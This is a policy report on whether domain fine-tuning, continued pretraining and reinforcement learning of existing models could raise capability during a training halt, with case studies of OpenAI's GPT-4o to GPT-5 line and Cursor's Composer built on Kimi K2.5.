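# Domain fine-tuning of existing frontier models during a halt on AI training

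## What a training halt would stop and what it might leave running

A halt on AI training would bar developers from building new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The obvious target is pretraining, the first and broadest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of general text and other data. But developers continue training models after pretraining, often on a single field such as code, science or medicine. If nobody may pretrain a new frontier model, can developers still use this later training to make existing ones more capable?

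Proposals for a halt usually limit computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a design in which states prohibit training runs above a set size, monitor AI chips for forbidden runs, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that would weaken the scheme. Such a design depends on what counts as a training run and how much of the run counts toward the limit. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that nearly every major AI regulation then in force or in draft assumed that larger pretraining runs drive progress, and that such rules become less effective if progress starts to come from other sources.

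There is a reasonable case that fine-tuning during a halt would be a small concern. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, reported a general view that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen data, mostly adjusts a model's general abilities and seldom adds much to them. If that view is right, a halt on pretraining alone would roughly freeze general capability, but if it fails for large enough runs, developers could still raise general capability through fine-tuning.

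### How developers make a current model

A language model is a neural network. Its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine what it does. Developers train it in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents these stages in unusual detail for a family of six models. The figures below are for the largest.

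Pretraining begins with an untrained network, which receives text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then slightly adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The K2-Horizon team pretrained its model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and material in many languages. This stage supplies most of the model's knowledge and uses most of the computation.

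Continued pretraining keeps the same prediction task but changes the data. The team trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with more long documents, reasoning and code. Developers often call this stage mid-training when it is part of building a new model. A company could also do it years later to somebody else's model, using a library of medical journals. The base model for any round of training is the model the developer starts from.

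Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. K2-Horizon's largest model trained on 330 billion tokens this way, a large amount for a stage that *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as drawing out and formatting existing abilities more than teaching new ones.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to favour attempts that score well, without using example answers. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Poolside, a company that makes coding models, does this. Many of the tasks start from a real change that a programmer made to public software. The model receives the code from before the change and a description of the problem, and has to produce a fix. The reward is 1 if the fix passes the software's own tests and 0 if it fails, with small penalties for things like malformed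 output.

The model attempts each task several times, and the algorithm compares the score of each attempt, or rollout, with the average score of the others. Suppose it makes eight rollouts of equal length, and two pass and score 1 while the other six fail and score 0. A passing rollout beats the average of the other seven, 1/7, by 6/7, and training makes that rollout more likely in proportion to the difference. A failing rollout falls 2/7 below the average of the others, so training makes it less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the task contributes nothing to training. Poolside therefore dropped tasks that its starting model always solved or never solved.

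So the method needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally and an easy, reliable way to check its outputs. Such checks are plentiful in code and mathematics but lacking in much of medicine, which is one reason to expect the answer to differ by field. Developers have been relying on the method more where it works, and the Interconnects newsletter post *What comes next with reinforcement learning* predicted fewer pretraining runs and longer reinforcement learning runs at the end of training.

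### Where pretraining ends

Post-training is the training a model undergoes after pretraining, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Whether it also includes continued pretraining depends on labelling. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) says that mid-training "lacks a standard definition", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "continued pretraining" and "annealing" as other names for it. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, counts 100 billion tokens of mid-training as part of making the base model, while Poolside counts about 60 billion tokens of mid-training as post-training.

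Pretraining and fine-tuning use somewhat different data. Poolside's fine-tuning data, for example, consists of chats, worked reasoning and coding sessions. But both stages adjust the same weights through the same sort of step. Pistillo and Villalobos write that the two "rely on the same fundamental operations" and differ in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects.

Engineers can work without a precise definition of "pretraining", but the lack of one is a problem for anyone drafting a halt. If a ban left the word undefined, a developer could train an existing model on several trillion tokens of broad text and call it post-training. One solution is to count the arithmetic operations used in training, whatever the stage is called.

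### Counting the computation

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. Two quantities give a good estimate for a language model: N, the number of weights in use, and D, the number of tokens that pass through them. Handling one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Hence the usual estimates, which both *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) and *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) adopt:

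- training ≈ 6 × N × D
- generating text ≈ 2 × N × D

N is the number of active weights (also called active parameters), which are the weights a model uses for any one token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a small part of the network. K2-Horizon's largest model has about 379 billion weights and uses about 23.6 billion of them per token. D is the number of tokens processed, so a text the model trains on three times counts three times.

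Take a model with 32 billion active parameters and train it on 100 billion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.9 × 10²² FLOP

That happens to match the mid-training of the larger Olmo 3 model. Pretraining a model of that size on 5.9 trillion tokens, the most used for any Olmo 3 model, would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly sixty times as much.

The same formula applied to K2-Horizon's largest model gives about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, 2.7 × 10²³ for mid-training and 4.7 × 10²² for supervised fine-tuning. The two later stages together come to almost 15 per cent of the pretraining figure, not counting any reinforcement learning, so it is no longer safe to assume that training after pretraining uses negligible compute. In early 2025 Pistillo and Villalobos put fine-tuning at typically under 1 per cent. Most of the difference is mid-training, which they may not have meant to include,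 but the supervised fine-tuning alone is above 2 per cent.

Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count because the model has to generate its own training data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates about 10 FLOP per active weight for each token in a rollout: 2 to generate the token, 2 to run a reference model over it, and 6 to update the weights. With 32 billion active parameters and 100 billion rollout tokens, that comes to 3.2 × 10²² FLOP. An inspector who counted only the updates would get 1.9 × 10²². The gap widens if the developer discards some rollouts without training on them.

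FLOP totals are a proxy for a model's ability. They measure how much arithmetic went into training, and better data or algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount.

### Three kinds of rule

A developer might have a general model with 100 billion active weights, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. After a halt takes effect, the developer might want to train the model further on 200 billion tokens of medical journals, textbooks and case notes, which would take 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

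A halt on pretraining alone would still allow developers to train existing models further. The medical run could go ahead, and so could a run ten times the size, as long as the developer can defend calling it something other than pretraining.

A cumulative compute rule adds all later training to the original training and tests the sum against a limit. The European Union's AI Act has such a threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) treats anything a provider does to a model after its "large pre-training run" as part of the same model's life. Crossing the threshold brings duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but a halt could use the same calculation to ban further training. Under a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP, the medical run would be lawful because it lifts the developer's total to 9.12 × 10²⁴. The developer could do seven more runs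 of that size before the next one exceeded the limit.

A post-training cap separately limits the FLOP a developer may use for further training of an existing model, however much the original training used. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets this cap at 10²³ FLOP. The medical run would exceed that by a fifth, but the developer could comply by cutting the data to 160 billion tokens. Such caps are rare. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and lists a strict post-training limit for only one. Drafters must also decide whether a cap covers each run or the sum of all runs, since a developer could get around a per-run cap by splitting a large run into several small ones.

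The rules differ more if the fine-tuning run is smaller or the base model is larger. Fine-tuning the hypothetical model on 1 billion tokens would take only 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Rule | 200 billion medical tokens, base model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 billion medical tokens, same base model | 1 billion medical tokens, base model already past 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining-only halt | goes ahead | goes ahead | goes ahead |
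| Cumulative compute rule, ban at 10²⁵ | goes ahead | goes ahead | stops |
| Post-training cap at 10²³ | stops | goes ahead | goes ahead |

The last column is the realistic one for frontier developers. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models that appeared to be past 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. A cumulative ban at that level would block all further training of those models, even a small run to fix a safety fault, while a cap would allow that run and any other of similar size. Drafters who want to permit more can write a carve-out, an exception that lets a named activity exceed the usual limit, and medicine is a natural candidate. How much a medical carve-out would weaken the halt depends on whether medical training also affects what a model can do outside medicine.

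### What a domain run can do to a model

Domain fine-tuning is any further training of an existing general model on one field, by any of the methods above. It can raise the model's scores in that field. It can also raise scores in other fields, which researchers call transfer, or lower them. One run can do all three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the medical run takes the model from 70 to 80 on a medical examination (the in-domain gain), from 60 to 63 on questions about contract law (transfer), and from 75 to 71 on translation (a loss).

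General capability means performance across many kinds of task, including kinds that the further training did not cover. Further training therefore raises general capability only if the model also improves on tasks outside that training, which is called transfer. The ten-point gain in medicine could matter a great deal to doctors without making the model more capable in general.

A model's improvement in the domain it is fine-tuned on can be enough to justify a halt when that domain is dangerous. Cybersecurity is the clearest case, and OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning in August 2026 because of cyber risk, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. A rule aimed at one dangerous field can name that field. Gains that transfer to other domains are harder for a halt to address, because a run that looks harmless on paper could improve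 the model on tasks the rule doesn't list.

Developers expect fine-tuning in one domain to weaken a model's other skills. Poolside gave about 22 per cent of its supervised fine-tuning mixture to material other than coding sessions so that the model would not forget those skills. It also found that reinforcement learning on code tended to erase the model's instruction-following behaviour unless earlier training had included examples of it. Training in one domain may also help in another. For two of its smaller models, the K2-Horizon team got a better coding specialist by starting from a version already trained on mathematics. This single comparison of starting points does not establish that mathematics alone would have raised the coding scores.

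Mixing general data into a fine-tuning run to preserve the model's other abilities makes transfer harder to detect. If a fifth of a "medical" run consists of general conversation and reasoning, an improvement in law might come entirely from that fifth rather than from the medical data. To find out which data caused the improvement, researchers need to give copies of the same base model equal amounts of training on different data, then compare their results on the same tests.

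## OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5: large gains with little new pretraining

Between May 2024 and August 2025, OpenAI made its models far more capable while apparently doing little new pretraining that lasted in its products. Although nobody had required OpenAI to stop pretraining, this period is the closest thing to a natural experiment on a pretraining-only halt, because much of the visible progress came from methods that such a halt would still allow.

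### What each model started from

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a general model, in May 2024. In September it released a preview of o1, the first of its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It announced a successor, o3, in December. In 2025 it released GPT-4.5 in February, a version of o3 in April, and GPT-5 in August.

OpenAI has confirmed little about how these models are related. Its clearest statement is in the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), which describes GPT-4.5 as the company's largest language model, with more pretraining than GPT-4o and broadly similar post-training. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, but does not identify the base model that either model started from.

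*Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tries to infer the rest of the family tree, mainly from two clues. A base model's knowledge stops around the time of its pretraining, so models with different cutoff dates probably have different bases. Bigger models also cost more to run, so models with similar prices are probably similar in size. The group guessed that o1 and the December version of o3 started from GPT-4o, and that the released o3 started from GPT-4.1, a cheaper general model from April 2025. It put GPT-4.5 at roughly five times the size of GPT-4o. It also forecast that GPT-5 would be GPT-4.5, or an equally large model, with added reasoning training. That forecast now looks wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about the other guesses.

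AI Futures Project treated GPT-4.1 as a new base, but Michelle Pokrass, who worked on the model at OpenAI, said in a 2025 podcast interview that the standard-size GPT-4.1 came from an older pretrained model with new mid-training and post-training. The older model was probably GPT-4o. Experiments on subliminal learning also suggest that the two models share a base. In these experiments, a model trained to prefer some animal generates strings of numbers, and a second model trains on the numbers. The second model tends to acquire the preference only if both started from the same initial weights, and the effect appeared between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

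It is less clear whether GPT-5 reuses an older pretraining run. Outside analysts tested how well models recall events from each month and found a similar dip for late 2023 in GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. That would fit a single old pretraining run followed by training on newer text. However, GPT-5 came out fifteen months after GPT-4o, which is ample time for a new run. The evidence somewhat favors a shared base, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

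Part of this dispute is over the term "new base model". AI Futures Project counts a model that receives more pretraining on new data as effectively a new base, while others reserve the term for a model trained from scratch. GPT-4.1 is a real example of the labelling problem that drafters of a halt would face.

The best-known claim about the period comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run "that was broadly deployed for a new frontier model" since GPT-4o. Reposts often omit the words "broadly deployed", which makes the claim sound much stronger than it is. GPT-4.5 was a large pretraining run, but OpenAI released it as a research preview and replaced it in ChatGPT six months later. So the claim could be true even if OpenAI did plenty of pretraining that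 didn't produce a lasting flagship.

### What improved

For the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI ran GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 through the same tests. If o1 started from GPT-4o, the results allow a comparison between the effect of adding reasoning training to GPT-4o and the effect of a much larger pretraining run. None of the tests below measures maths or coding skill.

| Test (per cent) | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
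|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about people, correct answers | 28 | 55 | 78 |
| Facts about people, invented answers (lower is better) | 52 | 20 | 19 |
| Questions that tempt a model into a stereotype, where the right answer is clear | 72 | 93 | 74 |
| Following the developer's instruction when a user contradicts it | 68 | 78 | 76 |
| Acting as a tutor and not giving away the answer | 33 | 95 | 77 |

More pretraining helped most with recall of facts. It barely changed the score on the stereotype questions, where o1 gained 21 points over GPT-4o. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 directly to handle conflicting instructions, and may well have done the same with o1, so the instruction and tutoring scores are poor evidence that reasoning training helped outside maths and science. The stereotype questions are better evidence, although o1 also had the benefit of thinking before it answered.

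OpenAI also reported broad gains for GPT-5. With web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45 per cent less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, and with reasoning on, about 80 per cent less likely than o3's. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. On an internal test of work from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics and sales, GPT-5 did better than o3 and matched or beat human experts in about half the cases.

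METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has a measure called the time horizon that covers the whole period. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR later revised its set of tasks, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives results on both the old and new sets. The GPT-4.5 figure is from OpenAI's system card and is for an earlier version of that model.

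| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | about 30 minutes | not given |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |

That is a fifteenfold rise on the original tasks and more than fortyfold on the revised ones. These estimates are very uncertain. METR's 95 per cent interval for GPT-5 on the revised tasks runs from 117 to 480 minutes, and in March 2026 METR corrected a further error that had affected its measurements. But this uncertainty is unlikely to explain the contrast with the preceding period, when the horizon on the original tasks rose only from 5 minutes for the first GPT-4 in March 2023 to 9 minutes for GPT-4o fourteen months later.

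Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These fields suit reinforcement learning, so the rise in time horizon is strong evidence of progress in technical work but much weaker evidence of progress in law or medicine.

### Measuring the gains in pretraining compute

Before reasoning models existed, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposed a way to measure later improvements that take less compute than retraining. Its measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute would have to increase for a model of the same family to reach the same score without the improvement. If fine-tuning lifts a model from 60 to 70 on some test, and the model would otherwise have needed five times its training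 compute to reach 70, the gain is 5.

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5 and some had a gain above 20, while the fine-tuning typically used under 1 per cent of the original training compute. Toolformer, a typical case, fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, using about 0.1 per cent of the model's pretraining compute. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and maths, although GPT-3 had used over 20 times as much training compute.

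Many of the gains were narrow, though. The example closest to domain fine-tuning was a model that its developers trained further on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text, using about 10 per cent of the original compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain above 67 on maths tests but only around 5 on broader science and engineering tests. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many standard language tests. These figures are rough because the team worked from other people's published results. The survey also includes better prompts and other techniques that involve no training, so a training halt would not affect them.

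*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI computing, makes a similar conversion for reasoning models. Epoch AI wrote that most language models had until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now spend $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI warned that the tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

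On this account, GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Other developers' training compute had also grown slowly. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute.

A developer barred from pretraining a larger model could instead give reasoning training to the largest base model it already has. OpenAI could have done this with GPT-4.5 but chose to work on a smaller model. Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training a model of that size would have taken too much time or too many experiments while OpenAI was under pressure from rivals. A halt that also applied to its rivals would remove much of that pressure, so existing base models may allow larger gains than OpenAI achieved in this period.

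The rules described earlier would treat the same post-training run differently. AI Futures Project treats 10²⁷ FLOP as 50 times GPT-4's training compute, which puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Post-training at the old ratio of one to a hundred would then take 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That adds only 1 per cent to a cumulative total, but it is twice the 10²³ FLOP cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

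Developers could not keep increasing post-training at this pace for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could scale it up tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at a hundredth of the pretraining budget would match that budget after eight months, and each further increase would be expensive. AI Futures Project estimates that post-training had already reached around 20 per cent of the pretraining budget for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some of OpenAI's gains in this period were a one-time benefit of starting from very low spending on post-training, whether or not reinforcement learning itself levels off.

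### What else could explain the gains

OpenAI changed many things at once. Longer thinking when answering explains some of the improvement. According to AI Futures Project, the December 2024 version of o3 used about 100 times as much computation on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as the released version did, which helps explain its very high scores. But longer thinking is a poor explanation for the step from o3 to GPT-5, because OpenAI reported that GPT-5 performed better than o3 with 50 to 80 per cent fewer output tokens.

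OpenAI compared GPT-5's factual accuracy with GPT-4o's with web search on, so GPT-5's lower error rate may reflect better searching more than better knowledge. A halt on pretraining would still allow longer thinking and better tools, so capability might not freeze, but gains from these sources are not evidence that further training raises capability.

OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5 on data generated by GPT-4.5, a larger model. Epoch AI raised the question of whether a larger model's compute should count toward the total for a smaller model trained on its outputs. AI Futures Project suspected that OpenAI routinely used its smartest models to generate training data for smaller ones. If it did so for GPT-5, some of GPT-5's gain came from GPT-4.5's large new pretraining run. Under a halt, a developer could use this method only with the large models it already had.

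Better training methods also contributed, and finding them takes additional computing power. Epoch AI estimated from press reports of OpenAI's projected spending that the company's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though the final GPT-5 run was probably smaller than the one for GPT-4.5. A halt that also restricted experiments would have slowed this progress more than a limit on final runs alone.

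The biggest problem with using this period to judge domain fine-tuning is that OpenAI's training was broad. The company worked on GPT-5's writing, coding, answers to health questions, honesty and tendency to flatter at the same time. When a model is trained in many domains at once, the gains from training in each one can look like transfer from the others. So the period is fairly good evidence that a halt on pretraining alone would not have stopped OpenAI's models from improving, but weak evidence about what a training run confined to code or medicine would do.

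### The return to larger pretraining runs

OpenAI continued to release small improvements after GPT-5. In November 2025, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Some outside analysts think GPT-5.2, released in December, used a new base model, because its price rose and its knowledge cutoff moved forward by eleven months.

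The clearer break came on 23 April 2026 with GPT-5.5. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* calls it the first base model the company had fully retrained since GPT-4.5. Firstpost had earlier reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model, then code-named Spud, as a new base that drew on nearly two years of research. By August SemiAnalysis had changed its view. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that OpenAI "has overcome their pre-training issues" and was working on a much larger model.

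The immediate gains were modest. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.4, released shortly before. The score rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and from 27.1 to 35.4 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. The gains were smaller on GDPval, which covers knowledge work in 44 occupations (83.0 to 84.9), and on BrowseComp, a test of web research (82.7 to 84.4). GPT-5.5 also used fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 on the same coding tasks.

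This comparison may understate what the new base contributed. GPT-5.4 probably came late in a line of models that had already received a great deal of reinforcement learning, while GPT-5.5 was the first release on its base. METR says it has no time horizon for GPT-5.5, so the model can't be compared with GPT-4o and GPT-5 on that scale.

A much bigger jump followed in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the model came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the FrontierMath tier where GPT-5.5 had scored 35.4, and credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to say whether Astra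 had a new pretrained base. Epoch AI had predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, and the size of the run suggests the prediction was right. But OpenAI has not said how it divided that compute, and much of it could have gone into reinforcement learning, which a pretraining-only halt would have allowed.

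## Cursor's Composer: a coding company retrains an open-weight general model

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, offers a cleaner test of single-domain training than OpenAI, whose training was broad. In March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, which it made by further training Kimi K2.5 on software engineering. Kimi K2.5 is a finished general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights and continue training them.

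Cursor left Kimi out of its launch announcement. A developer found the name within hours by intercepting traffic from Cursor's software, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Moonshot then confirmed the connection in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, which also said Cursor had access to Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership. Under a halt, the omission would have been more serious, because a cumulative compute rule works only if regulators know which model a developer started from.

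### Choosing the base model

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares three open-weight candidates, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, on three tests: knowledge of code libraries, reconstructing a file after a long series of edits, and predicting Cursor's own private code. Kimi came first only on library knowledge, with 83.2 per cent, and DeepSeek V3.2 did best on the other two. Cursor chose Kimi because its results were generally strong and it ran efficiently on the company's systems.

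The team ignored how well the candidate models performed as coding agents, because reinforcement learning can change that drastically. If that is right, a regulator who tests existing models at the start of a halt could badly underestimate how capable they would become with further training.

### Training on code

Cursor began with continued pretraining on a mixture that was mostly code. It trained mostly on sequences of about 32,000 tokens, then on sequences of up to 256,000 so that the model could handle long sessions and large codebases. It then did a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. Cursor has not published token counts for these stages, but its research lead, Federico Cassano, described the continued pretraining as "almost sort of pre-training scale" in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview. He also said the mixture included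 some general web data.

According to Cassano, this stage teaches the model about code libraries and common patterns. The model learns to write code but not to tell correct code from faulty code. The later reinforcement learning is meant to teach it that distinction.

The team tested how the two stages interact on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion per token. They made three versions of it, with a small, a medium and a large amount of continued pretraining. They then fine-tuned each version on the same small supervised dataset and gave each an identical reinforcement learning run. Versions with a lower prediction loss, meaning they gave the correct next token a higher probability, later earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning.

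The result suggests that reinforcement learning works better on a model that already knows the field well, though the experiment covered only three versions of one model, and both the loss and the reward concerned code. If a halt classed Cursor's first stage as pretraining and banned it, developers could still do reinforcement learning but would probably gain less from it.

### Practice in copies of real coding sessions

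For the reinforcement learning, Cursor built simulated sessions that copied its product as closely as possible. Each task put the model in a virtual computer with a codebase and the usual Cursor tools for reading and editing files, running commands, and searching the code or the web. Cursor scored each attempt on whether the code was correct, concise and in line with good engineering practice. It also rewarded clear communication and penalized spending too much effort on easy tasks.

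When a session grew too long for the model to process at once, the model summarized its work and continued from the summary. Cursor used the score at the end of the session to train the model on its summaries as well as its code, so it learned to keep the information it would need later. As training went on, Cursor shifted towards harder tasks.

In Composer's training, only the weight updates need a single large cluster. Cassano said that Cursor spread the whole run over four clusters around the world and, when demand was low, used chips that normally serve customers. An inspector who looked only for large training clusters would therefore miss much of the computation. Cursor also trains Composer on the reactions of real users and releases updated versions several times a day. It is hard to say when such a training run ends, so a cap on each run would be difficult to apply.

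The technical report also gives the average score across attempts, and the best score among several attempts at the same task, as reinforcement learning progresses. The average can rise simply because the model becomes more reliable at tasks it could already solve. For example, a model that solves one task half the time and never solves a second has an average of 25 per cent. If training makes it solve the first task every time, the average rises to 50 per cent, but the model still never solves the second. A rise in the best score means that the model has begun to solve tasks on which all its earlier attempts failed.

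Cursor found that both scores rose together on tasks it had kept out of training. The team concluded that reinforcement learning had widened the range of problems the model could solve, as well as making it more reliable on problems it could already solve. But a model that solves a task once in a thousand attempts will nearly always fail all sixteen attempts, and if training raises the rate to one in ten, sixteen attempts will usually include a success. The finding therefore shows a practical gain, but it doesn't settle the wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new ability.

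### What Cursor gained in coding

Cursor reports results on three main tests. CursorBench uses tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers, often with a vague request and a large amount of code to change. SWE-bench Multilingual tests whether models can fix reported problems in public software, and Terminal-Bench covers command-line work. The scores below are percentages from the technical report and from Cursor's product page, *Composer*.

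| Model | CursorBench 3 | CursorBench 3.1 (harder) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, as run by Cursor | 36.0 | not given | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figures | not given | not given | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | not given | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | not given | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 52.2 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | not given | 63.2 | 79.8 | 69.3 |

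How much Composer 2 improved on its base model, Kimi, depends heavily on the test. It gained 25 points on CursorBench, the test closest to its training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it gained almost 9 points over Kimi's score in Cursor's software but less than 1 point over the score Moonshot reported. Part of the apparent gain may therefore come from familiarity with Cursor's tools. On Terminal-Bench, however, it gained 11 points over Moonshot's reported score.

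The earlier models give some idea of what reinforcement learning does alone. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor made Composer 1.5 by scaling up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same base as Composer 1, using more compute than the base's pretraining. Scores rose by 6 to 9 points, a modest gain for a twentyfold increase. Composer 2 then improved by 8 to 17 points, but Cursor had changed the base model and added continued pretraining, so the gain can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning.

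Composer 2.5, from May 2026, is a better test of how much more a developer can get from one base, because Cursor again started from Kimi K2.5. It beat Composer 2 by 11 points on the harder CursorBench, 6 on SWE-bench Multilingual and almost 8 on Terminal-Bench. It scored close to Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on all three tests, but about 13 points below GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench. Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm, ranked it third on its index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

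Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to more training, harder tasks and new methods. By this stage the model was solving most of its training problems, so Cursor created 25 times as many artificial tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one type, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild the feature so that the program's original tests pass.

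Cursor also uses training to correct individual mistakes within a long session. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, for example, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the probabilities of the model's next tokens. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

Cursor meant the artificial tasks to reward building features, but they also rewarded reverse engineering, which is useful in cyberattacks. In one case the model found a leftover file from a type-checking program and worked out its format to recover the deleted code's function signature. In another it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct part of a missing library. Kimi K2.5 may already have been capable of both before Cursor's training.

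### How much of the compute was Cursor's

Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor gives its own share as 85 per cent. Cursor's shares are of all the compute that went into each model, including Moonshot's, and they cover continued pretraining as well as reinforcement learning.

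Co-founder Aman Sanger had described Composer 2's further training as "a 4x scale-up". The phrase is ambiguous, but it agrees with Robinson's figure if Sanger meant that the finished model took four times as much compute as its base.

Moonshot's figures make it possible to turn these shares into FLOP. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that Moonshot first trained a text model, Kimi K2, on 15 trillion tokens. It then trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, followed by 0.7 trillion tokens of longer material. The model has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active. At 6 FLOP per active weight per token:

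- Kimi K2: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴
- text and images: the same again, 2.9 × 10²⁴
- longer material: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (0.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³

The total is about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that was a quarter of Composer 2's compute, Cursor's part was three times as much, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For Composer 2.5, the ratio of Cursor's part to that total is 85 to 15, or about 5.7, so Cursor's part was 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

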